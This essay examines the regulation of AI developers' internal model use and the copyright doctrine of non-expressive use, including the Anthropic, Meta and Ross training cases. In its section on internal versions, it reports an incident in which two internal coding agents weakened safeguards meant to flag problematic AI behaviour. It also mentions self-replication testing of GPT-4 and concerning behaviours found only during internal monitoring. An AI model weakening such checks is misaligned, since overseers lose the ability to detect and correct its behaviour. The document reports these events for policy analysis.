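# Regulating what AI developers do internally when only outputs are visible

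## What happens inside an AI company and what outsiders can see

Regulation of internal AI development concerns a company's legal duties while it builds an AI model and while only its own staff can use it. Most technology law applies only once a company sells a product or publishes something. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this approach to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins, that the risk lies in use by outsiders, and that a company's duties start when it enters the market. A similar view is well developed in copyright law, where courts have often allowed copying when no human reads the copies. This approach matters for AI because developers now do much consequential work with models that no customer has seen.

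A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that produces the weights from data. Weights do nothing on their own, so a developer connects the model to an interface, and usually to tools and permissions, to form a system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also counts prompts and the databases a model can consult as part of the system, because they strongly affect what it can do. The same weights can run both a public chatbot and an internal tool that edits the company's own software, and a law that covers one of these systems may not cover the other.

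### One model, from data to release

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model is several generations old, but enough dates are public to trace its history from beginning to end.

Work on a model starts with data. In the system card (a developer's public account of a model's risks and safeguards) accompanying its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described GPT-4's sources broadly, as "licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". The company also filtered the data, for example to reduce the amount of erotic material that broke its usage policies. Outsiders can observe only fragments of this stage. A website's operator may notice a crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, in the site's logs, and a publisher that sells a licence knows what it sold, but neither can tell which pages ended up in which model.

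Training comes next, and for GPT models it often has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. In the second, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means adjusting its weights with further data, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. An outsider who sees only that a data centre is drawing electricity can't tell whether it is training a model or serving customers. The public knows that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 because OpenAI gave the date in the system card seven months later.

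Before GPT-4's release, even outsiders with privileged access tested different versions from the one the public received, on terms that OpenAI set. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour while it continued to change the model. They worked with early versions, including "GPT-4-early", which had few safety measures. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the version meant for the public, "GPT-4-launch", on March 10, 2023, days before release. One of the invited testers, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources without human help. It found the versions it had ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune any of them and never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some of the respects that had limited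 the earlier ones.

Once a model is released, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists report its failures and competitors make comparisons. Kwon and Casper point out that these signals reach a regulator whether or not the company discloses anything. Independent evaluators can also run their own tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tests publicly available models for skills relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests, done in November 2026. However, these sources reveal little about the versions that came before the released model or what staff did with them.

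### Internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Release makes a model available to someone outside the developer, by sale, subscription, programming interface or download. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is in operation. During development, people are building a tool that does not yet do its job, while an internally deployed system performs tasks and generates value, though only for the organisation that made it.

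This second line is hard to apply. A model can go from an experiment among a few researchers to a tool the whole company relies on without being deployed on any particular day. One team can also be using it while another is still training it.

Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a developer may be the only user of a model temporarily or for the model's entire life. GPT-4, the standard example of temporary exclusive use, was available inside OpenAI for about six months before release. OpenAI describes the months after August 2022 as a time of evaluation, adversarial testing and improvement, so the example is better evidence of how long a capable model can stay inside a company than of how much ordinary work staff did with it. Stix and colleagues add a few other cases, while conceding that the public evidence is thin. OpenAI had its voice-generating model Voice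 Engine in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. An example of permanent exclusive use is Meta's TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests and was used only on Meta's own Instagram and Facebook platforms. Safe Superintelligence says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds before then will probably stay inside the company.

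Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published the system card on April 7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online digest of that card. It eventually released the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Before giving staff the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours assessing its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matched what the company intended. *Section 1* of the digest calls this a first for Anthropic. The assessment found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours. According to *Section 4a*, these emerged only later, while the company was monitoring internal use. Anthropic therefore learned some of the most important facts about its model during the weeks of staff use, and outsiders depended on the company to disclose them.

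Outsiders often have to guess what AI companies are doing internally. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart of what its researchers' use of AI agents would cost at list prices. The cost was roughly $150 a day per researcher into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said his "best guess" was that the rise began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That may well be right, but Willison had to infer the internal deployment of a leading model from a cost chart, and could do so only because OpenAI had chosen to publish it.

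### How internal versions differ, and what they do

A model that staff use may have the same name as the public one but behave quite differently. Developers train public versions to refuse harmful requests and add filters. For research, they often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to use less restricted models internally, since safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and a company that worries about its reputation with customers has less reason to worry about its employees.

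What an internal AI system has permission to do may matter more than what it refuses to do. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read the company's private code, write experimental code, use other AI systems and start training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every request, so one person with the right access could change how a system behaves for many others.

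When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, they had to argue much of this from likelihood because they found no public evidence of what developers let their internal systems access. Some evidence is now public. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reported using the model widely inside the company, often with "greater affordances" (resources and opportunities for action) than earlier models had and with less frequent human intervention. The comparison is with earlier models, so it does not establish how far internal permissions exceeded those of outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) recounts an October 2026 OpenAI incident report describing two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, which a customer's chatbot would not have been in a position to do.

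Writers on this subject worry most about companies using AI internally for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, systems that carry out programming work over many steps, complete the research tasks that staff give them. Its headline estimate is that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's figures by type of work for August to mid-October, which were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

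These numbers do not isolate improvement in the models because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they delegate. People who have learned where agents fail will presumably stop sending them that work. The volume of use is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the later figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and adds that running time measures activity and is a poor guide to quality.

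According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for some caution. However, METR, an outside assessor, also judged that AI help probably explained most of a recent speed-up at the company.

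OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It had paused some training after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But when an agent debugs the next model's training run, its work is both internal deployment of one model and development of another. A statute that regulates "use" and exempts "research" has to specify which category covers such work.

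### Where law can attach

A legal duty needs a trigger, an event that makes it apply. In the life of a model there are four points at which a legislature or court can place one:

- **Acquiring inputs.** Copying a book into a training set can be a trigger, and so can collecting personal data.
- **The internal process.** A duty can begin when a training run passes a set amount of computation, or when staff start to rely on the model.
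- **The output.** Here the law waits for a particular result, such as an answer that defames someone or reproduces a protected text.
- **Release.** The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to others.

An AI system can produce output that is never released. A public chatbot's output goes directly to users outside the company, but an in-house research agent can produce code, experimental results and changes to other systems all day without any of it leaving the company. A rule about harmful output could cover that work in principle, but in practice such rules usually depend on someone outside the company receiving the output and objecting to it.

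A law's scope is the set of acts it applies to, and its visibility is whether a regulator, a court or an injured person can find out that such an act took place. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, has scope over some internal uses of AI but provides very little visibility into them. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. Kwon and Casper think this duty would arguably cover a company that trained a model with 10^26 computing operations and used it only to automate its own research. But the department can send a request only to a company it knows to be covered, and it would have no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not help, because the bill defines deployment as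 giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could be in breach for years without being detected, unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

Internal work can also be visible to outsiders yet unregulated. One member of OpenAI's team, quoted in an online discussion of *Research acceleration*, warned that AI's contribution to its own improvement will "by default" be seen only inside a few leading laboratories. OpenAI made part of that work visible by publishing, but a statute triggered only by a model's release would still leave the work unregulated.

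## Non-expressive use: copying that no human reads

Copyright law applies to what a company does internally because it covers the making of copies. The US Copyright Act reserves copying a book to the copyright owner, even if the copy sits on a private server and nobody else ever sees it. But US courts have excused a great deal of this copying where little or none of the text reached a reader. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called this "non-expressive use" and developed a theory to justify it. The theory concerns authors and readers, but it is also an unusually full argument for judging a technology by what it communicates to people.

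In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, Sag (2009) argued that copying generally should not count as infringement if it does not communicate the author's original expression to the public. The article dealt with technologies that copy works automatically and in bulk, as raw material for algorithms and indexes. Its examples were a search engine's stored copies of web pages, thumbnails in image search, Google's scanning of library books, and Turnitin, the plagiarism checker for student essays.

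Sag's wording has shifted since. *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024), a critical article, quotes a 2019 definition that depends on whether the copier intends "human enjoyment, appreciation, or comprehension of the copied expression as expression". In the more recent *Non-Expressive Use*, Sag writes of copying that does not communicate a work's expression "to any human reader", and counts machine learning as an example. The change from "the public" to "any human reader" matters inside a company because employees are human readers but not the public.

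### Sag's argument

Sag, in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), sets out the reasoning at length. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright protects original expression, meaning the particular form an author gave to a work. Facts, ideas and methods stay free for anyone to use.
2. It protects that expression against unauthorised communication to the public.
3. Some copying communicates no original expression to anyone. Copying web pages to build a search index is an example.
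4. Such copying leaves the author's protected interest untouched, so the law should not treat it as infringement.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is far from obvious, since the Act lists reproduction as an exclusive right separate from performance or display. Sag infers the premise from how the rest of copyright law works. The rights of performance and display explicitly concern the public. When courts decide whether one work is too similar to another, they ask how an ordinary observer would perceive the two. In *New York Times v. Tasini*, a dispute over newspaper articles in databases, the Supreme Court considered how the articles appeared to their audience rather than how the databases stored them. Courts have also generally refused to find infringement based on unpublished drafts.

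Sag wanted courts to apply the principle through fair use. Under that defence a court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Sag argued that a non-expressive purpose should count as strongly in the copier's favour as the best parody or criticism does, and that copying a whole work matters little if none of it reaches an audience. The market factor, in Sag's view, covers only "expressive substitution", where people use the copy in place of the original, and nobody can use an index that way.

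The argument also has a practical side, because a search engine for books needs nearly all the books, and Sag estimated that clearing the rights for Google's collection would have cost between one and ten billion dollars before any royalties. Sag therefore preferred cheap ways for owners to opt out, such as the standard file for excluding web crawlers, and thought that offering one should help a defendant's case. Software was an exception because people use programs for their function, so a rule that allowed every functional use would leave software with little copyright protection.

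### Four cases

In the early 1990s the publisher Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without taking a licence that would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of its games. Its engineers bought a console and three cartridges, converted the machine-readable code into a form programmers can read, and printed it out. They annotated the printouts and wrote a manual that, by their account, described only what a game needed to run on the console. Accolade then used the manual to adapt its own games. Each game contained 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes, of which 20 to 25 came from Sega.

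In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Reinhardt (1992), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that intermediate copying may infringe a copyright owner's exclusive rights "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes those rights". The statute covered Accolade's printouts and working files. The court rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies cannot infringe unless the final product resembles the original, which would have made infringement depend only on outputs.

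Accolade won on fair use instead, on the conditions that disassembling the code was the only way to reach its unprotected functional parts and that the company had a legitimate reason for wanting them. Three of the four factors favoured Accolade. The fourth counted against it because it had copied whole programs, but the court gave this very little weight because the ultimate use was so limited. The case does not fit the phrase "copying that no human reads" very well, since engineers studied the printouts. *Copyright for Literate Robots* (Grimmelmann, 2015) explains the result by how the engineers read. They wanted technical information, whereas a customer would have played the games for entertainment.

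Seventeen years later the Fourth Circuit considered Turnitin in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). High-school students had to submit their essays to the service, which compared each one with those in its database and stored it, complete and unaltered, to check against future essays. The court held that this was fair use because the purpose was "completely unrelated to expressive content", and it noted that employees did not read the archive. Grimmelmann thinks that if checking for plagiarism is a permissible purpose, it should not matter whether computers or employees compare the essays. *Sega* supports him, because engineers read the copied code in that case and the court still found fair use.

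The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014) is the clearest example of the theory. A group of universities had pooled digital scans of more than ten million works. Public searches showed only the page numbers where a term appeared and how often it appeared on each page, unless the copyright holder allowed more. The court held that the searchable database was fair use, stressing that it put no "new, human-readable copies" into circulation. The plaintiffs argued that they had lost the chance to sell licences for search, but the court answered that lost licence fees count only when the use replaces the original, which a list of page numbers does not do.

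The court still asked whether the library reasonably needed all four full sets of copies, which it held on two servers and two backup tapes. It accepted the explanation that the second server shared the traffic and the tapes guarded against disaster. The library also kept images of every page. It conceded that search did not require them, so the court considered them separately, together with the library's service for people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print. The court held that this service, which gave people full texts to read, was also fair use, but not transformative, because the authors wrote the books to be read.

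Security mattered because a leak would have let anyone read the previously unread copies. The authors warned that hackers might release millions of books. The library replied with evidence of video surveillance, biometric sensors, encrypted tapes and locked racks to which nine people held keys. The authors barely contested this evidence, and the court saw no basis for thinking a breach likely, but it left room for a future claim on different evidence.

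Google's own project showed readers somewhat more text. By the time the Second Circuit decided *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the company had scanned over 20 million books, and its public search engine displayed "snippets" from them, each usually an eighth of a page. A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, and repeating the search produced the same three. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted, and it removed any book from snippet view at the rights holder's request.

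The court held that copying the books for search was fair use, and that showing snippets was too, "at least under present conditions". Judge Pierre Leval wrote, in a sentence Grimmelmann quotes, that how much the defendant copies matters less than "the amount and substantiality of what is thereby made accessible to a public" that might accept it as a substitute. The court also noted that Google protected the scans with the same systems it used for its own confidential information, and found no unreasonable risk from hackers "at this time and on the record before us".

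These decisions support a pure output rule less than their results suggest. The courts treated the internal copying as needing an excuse, and in the library cases they examined how the defendant stored and guarded the copies before excusing it. They could do so because the copying was already known. Accolade was selling games, the universities and Google ran public search services, and the students had submitted the essays themselves. Copyright's scope included the first internal copy, but that copy became visible largely through the product or service that used it.

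In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the music, since even an expert musician could not read them. This left the rolls outside copyright even though they existed to produce music for people to hear, and Congress changed the law the next year. Grimmelmann argues that a complete exemption for machine-readable copies would repeat the mistake. If the law starts with a broad rule against copying and then allows a broad defence, a court can consider whether the copying eventually serves a human audience.

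### Why an internal copy can still infringe

Keeping a copy inside a company does not make the use non-expressive. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company's researchers photocopied scientific articles to keep on their shelves and read later. As Sag recounts, the Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, because the researchers wanted the copies for the same reason anyone would buy the originals, and publishers already had a workable way of selling licences.

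A closer case involved Dish Network, which sold video recorders that skipped advertisements. The company copied television programmes to check that the feature worked, and used these copies only at its own facilities. The court accepted that skipping advertisements was fair use but held that the internal test copies were not. Grimmelmann notes that this result is hard to reconcile with *Sega*, which allowed intermediate copying, and easier to explain under Sag's theory, because employees watched the programmes. Cases like these favour Sag's later phrase, "any human reader", over the earlier reference to the public.

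They also help distinguish non-expressive use from some related ideas. Maurizio Borghi and Stavroula Karapapa's term "non-display uses" of works, taken literally, would cover Dish's test copies because no customer saw them, even though employees could still enjoy what was on them. The rule that facts are free is narrower. It lets anyone reuse the information in a book, but it does not settle whether they may copy the whole book to get that information. Accolade argued that the rule did allow this kind of copying, and Reinhardt rejected the argument before turning to fair use.

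Sag and other scholars filed briefs in both library cases, but the judges relied on the idea of transformative use and did not adopt the label "non-expressive". A use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. A standard example is the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which put borrowed expression before an audience. Sag treats the two ideas as separate applications of one principle, that a use should not substitute for the author's expression. In the Google case, he considers scanning whole books for search non-expressive and showing the snippets transformative in the traditional sense.

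The distinction matters when one set of internal copies feeds several services. TVEyes recorded broadcasts from some 1,400 television and radio stations and made them searchable. The trial court held that copying for search was fair use, and Fox News did not challenge that ruling on appeal. It did challenge a function that let customers watch and share ten-minute clips, and in 2018 the Second Circuit held that this function was not fair use, because clips of that length could replace the programmes. Both services used the same recordings but differed in what customers received.

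### Versions in statute

Under fair use, courts work out the principle case by case, at the expense of whoever gets sued. Some legislatures have instead written exceptions in advance. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, the closest to Sag's idea, covers uses whose purpose is not the enjoyment of the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work. Sag describes it as permitting non-expressive use unless the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", which leaves a court some room to weigh harm to the owner even when nobody reads the copy.

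Singapore and the European Union instead define which activity is permitted. Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works to improve a computer program. The copier must have lawful access to the material and can share the copies only in limited circumstances. Unlike an American defendant, a company in Singapore can check these conditions before it starts copying. It may also rely on the country's general fair use clause.

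The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Article 3 covers not-for-profit research. Article 4 is also open to companies, but it is narrower in other respects, and copyright owners can opt out of it. In Sag's theory, letting owners opt out is a courtesy that strengthens a fair use defence, but under Article 4 an opt-out removes the exception. A company may then infringe by mining a book even if no human reads it. The owner still has to find out about the mining, and the exception does little to help with that.

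### Objections

Grimmelmann calls the doctrine "impeccably correct" in the cases US courts had decided when he wrote, but he objects to what it rewards. A scholar who reads a few books closely has to pay for each, while one who runs software over a million books owes their authors nothing. This gives businesses a reason to have machines do their reading and to copy on a larger scale. The rule also applies regardless of purpose, so it would seem to protect spammers who chop up other people's writing to get past a filter. Grimmelmann finds it odd that copyright law, which is built on respect for human readers, favours machines.

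One scholar gets word counts and the other gets the books. If copyright exists to let authors control who reads their expression, it makes sense to charge only the scholar who reads. This reasoning works less well for the worry about scale, because a million copies may together matter to society even if each one harms no author. Grimmelmann's example is AI. He argues that free bulk copying plainly helps people build more capable systems, but that it is much harder to connect it with research on keeping such systems under human control. He calls the suggestion tentative and asks which of the four factors includes "existential risk to humanity".

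Sag replies that none of them should, because courts should stick to principles internal to copyright. A judge who decided fair use by the technology's effects on society would have to settle whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 1 percent or 0.00001 percent. The same judge might have to allow a researcher to copy photographs to train software that recognises zebras, but forbid the identical process for human faces. The *HathiTrust* court took a similar view. It said that usefulness is not the test, correcting the trial judge, who had relied on the library's "invaluable" contribution to knowledge. This is a good answer to how judges should decide copyright cases, but it means that a fair use ruling establishes only that the copying does not unfairly displace the author's work, and leaves open whether the technology is safe.

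Brauneis attacks the concept itself, arguing that Sag and others slide between three meanings of "expression":

- **Constitutive expression** is the set of creative choices an author makes, such as the misspellings George Saunders gives to a fox who narrates a story.
- **Actionable expression** is a group of those choices large enough that copying it into another work would infringe.
- **Felt expression** is the aesthetic reaction of someone who experiences the work.

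The copying in *Sega* was non-expressive in the first sense, because Accolade had no interest in the creative choices in Sega's games. Brauneis argues that training a generative AI model is different. Developers of image generators train on pictures whose labels name colours, textures, artistic schools and thousands of individual artists, because they want the model to reproduce those qualities on request. Turnitin is hard to classify under this analysis. Its software has no use for students' style, but it can detect plagiarism only by comparing the words they chose.

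In the second sense, training is non-expressive as long as the model's output does not closely resemble any particular work. But the same is true of a novelist who learns from other novels and writes something new, and novelists get no general exemption from paying for what they read. Only the third sense distinguishes the machine from the novelist, because a computer does not enjoy the works it copies. Brauneis thinks the law should ignore that difference, because authors write to teach as well as to please, and a rule that exempted only learning without enjoyment would put human authors at a disadvantage.

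Brauneis concedes that Sag might reject the three categories, and Sag's 2024 argument suggests a way to do so. Its test is whether protected expression reaches a person, which combines the first sense with the third. This lets the theory consistently distinguish the novelist's copy, which reaches a person, from the training copy, which does not. But Sag and Brauneis still disagree about what authors are entitled to sell. Sag thinks it is access to their expression, and that information extracted from a work does not satisfy the public's demand for the work itself. Brauneis thinks it also includes the value of learning from the work, whoever or whatever does the learning. The library cases do not settle this disagreement, because building a search index does not involve learning how to write, and the dispute has since moved to lawsuits over generative AI.

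Even Brauneis would treat some internal work leniently. The financial data company Bloomberg was sued over a language model it had trained on copyrighted works, and argued that the project was for internal research only. Brauneis has some sympathy for copying to find out whether a technique works at all, because a developer can hardly persuade investors to pay for millions of licences before it has evidence of success. He would count it heavily in Bloomberg's favour if the company had only been testing what was possible and had not used the model's output in running its business. On that view, the leniency would end when a company started using the model in its business, even if no outsider ever used it.

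## When courts looked inside AI training

Bloomberg's lawsuit was one of many. By March 2026, US courts had nearly one hundred active copyright suits over generative AI models, according to Bruni's *Training on Trial*. Most allege that a developer trained on protected works without permission, and only some also allege that the model's output copies those works. The usual complaint is therefore about training, which customers don't see, and a court that fully accepted Sag's theory could dismiss it at the start. The courts that have ruled so far have instead examined where the developer got its copies, what it kept and what it was building.

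### Is training a generative model non-expressive?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) treats collecting data, preparing it and training on it as separate points where a developer may infringe copyright unless fair use applies. The Office accepts that developers want a model to learn patterns that carry over to new situations, and that a model that simply stores its examples is a failure. But it rejects the description of generative training as "non-expressive".

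The Office's main reason is what the model learns. Developers train language models on long stretches of text, so the models learn how writers choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Office considers this choice and arrangement the essence of written expression. Developers of image models select attractive pictures because they want the models to produce attractive pictures. The Office concludes that if a finished model will produce expressive work, the copying used to train it had an expressive purpose.

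The Office also rejects the comparison with a human student. A student may learn from every book in a library but may not copy them all to do so. People also remember imperfectly what they read, whereas training starts from perfect copies.

Even so, the Office did not call training unlawful. It thought that training on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, though how transformative depends on what the developer does with the model. In its view, training is easiest to defend when the model is for research, or for a closed system whose task does not compete with the works, such as moderating online content. By that reasoning, training a model that a company keeps in house to debug its software might be easier to defend than training a public chatbot on the same books.

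Sag's answer follows from the theory's test, which is whether an author's expression reaches a person. A model can learn a great deal from a novelist's choice of words without giving any reader a passage from the novel. In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), Sag conceded that the argument weakens when a model reproduces its training material. Image generators, for example, can draw a recognisable Snoopy because the character appears in so many training pictures. Sag and the Office would probably agree about a model that reproduces novels, but they disagree about one that writes new novels and draws readers away from the old ones. The Office counts that loss of readers as a harm to the market, and Sag's theory does not.

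Edward Lee, another law professor, disputes that supposed harm. According to Bruni, Lee traces the theory behind it to comments the Office received after opening its inquiry in 2023, and has written an article testing the theory against the Constitution. Lee also argues that making developers buy licences would put American companies at a disadvantage against state-supported Chinese ones. This argument helps developers, but it appeals to a technology's social effects, which Sag wants judges to leave out of copyright cases.

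### Three acts at Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* separates internal conduct from output unusually well. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024 but did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had given any user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent that. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling therefore concerned only what had happened inside the company.

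Anthropic had built a central digital library from pirated and purchased books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis. In 2024 it switched to buying printed books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic selected books from the library for training and kept the rest, intending to store everything indefinitely.

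Alsup considered each act separately. He held that training on the authors' books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative" and comparing the model to a reader who studies good writing to write something different. The authors argued that the finished model held compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic, because no such copy reached the public.

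Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each paper copy, and the scan that replaced it took up less space and was easier to search. The company ended up with no more copies than it had bought and did not share the scans with anyone outside.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently because he considered building a permanent, general-purpose library a use separate from training, and Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. He ruled that fair use did not excuse pirating books the company could have bought. Buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He also doubted that a developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site even if it immediately used the file for training and then deleted it.

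No outsider read either set of files, so a test of outputs would have treated the scanned books and the pirated ones alike. They differed in how Anthropic got them. The result resembles the older *Texaco* decision on photocopied journal articles, where a company also built up a private stock of works that publishers were willing to sell.

Alsup left the damages for a trial. US law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim, without proving lost sales, between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, depending on how culpable the infringer was. With hundreds of thousands of books in the class, even the minimum would have come to hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

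A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, and calls the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case.

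The settlement's terms follow Alsup's distinction. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up claims over its past conduct but kept any claims over Claude's output. Anthropic got no licence for future training, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain a model. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning on fair use.

### Meta and the flooded market

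Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate collections, but Chhabria did not treat this as decisive. He judged the downloads as a step towards training, which he considered highly transformative, whereas Alsup had judged the library separately. The outcome of a case can therefore depend heavily on whether the court treats a company's internal work as one act or several.

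Chhabria worried much more than Alsup about how a trained model affects authors' income. Under the theory of market dilution, a model can harm the market for a book without copying a sentence of it, by making it cheap to produce vast numbers of competing books. A reader who wants a spy novel may buy a generated one, and if enough readers do so, fewer people can earn a living writing them. Chhabria thought this harm would often defeat fair use, but Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of it. He stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments, and he did not declare Meta's training lawful in general. He left for later a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

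Alsup had rejected the same market dilution theory, finding it speculative and comparing the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write. Bruni thinks the theory strains copyright law. Copyright doesn't protect style, but under this theory an author could win compensation for competition from books that share only a style with the author's own.

Dilution concerns an internal act but depends on what happens in a market, so it would be hard to accuse a developer of it if the developer never released a model or sold anything the model wrote. Bruni proposes a broader harm, "value extraction", in which a developer draws expressive value from authors' works without supporting the incentives that produced them. Value extraction could happen entirely inside a company. No court has yet adopted the theory, and taken literally it would also cover much ordinary reading and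 research.

Lee objects that if developers must buy and scan every book, Alsup's approach favours rich companies over start-ups and university researchers. This worry about competition is reasonable, but a rule that excused piracy whenever the purpose was good enough would also favour whoever was most willing to take the risk.

### An appeals court rules on training

The first US appeals court decision on AI training concerned a much smaller company, Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to sell a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. Its competitor was Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion, and link them to the passages they summarise.

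Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* how Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train its software to recognize a good answer. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross turned the memos into training data. The finished product showed users only text from the opinions.

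*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a case-tracking page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes the question in Ross's appeal as whether fair use protects its "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that fair use does not protect it. The court upheld the trial judge's finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

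Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But the court compared the ultimate purposes of the two companies' uses. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use minimally transformative at best.

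*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court distinguished the older cases on copying that no reader sees. Google's book search served a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them, whereas Ross hoped its customers would leave Westlaw. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach the functional parts it was free to use. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was easier, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

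The third factor, how much the defendant took, matters most for the output theory. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (2025) notes that the trial judge decided this factor for Ross in the February 2025 ruling under appeal. The judge reasoned that Ross had not made the headnotes available to the public, much as the Second Circuit had reasoned about Google's snippets. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and decided the factor for Thomson Reuters. The absence of copied text in the output therefore no longer helped Ross on this factor.

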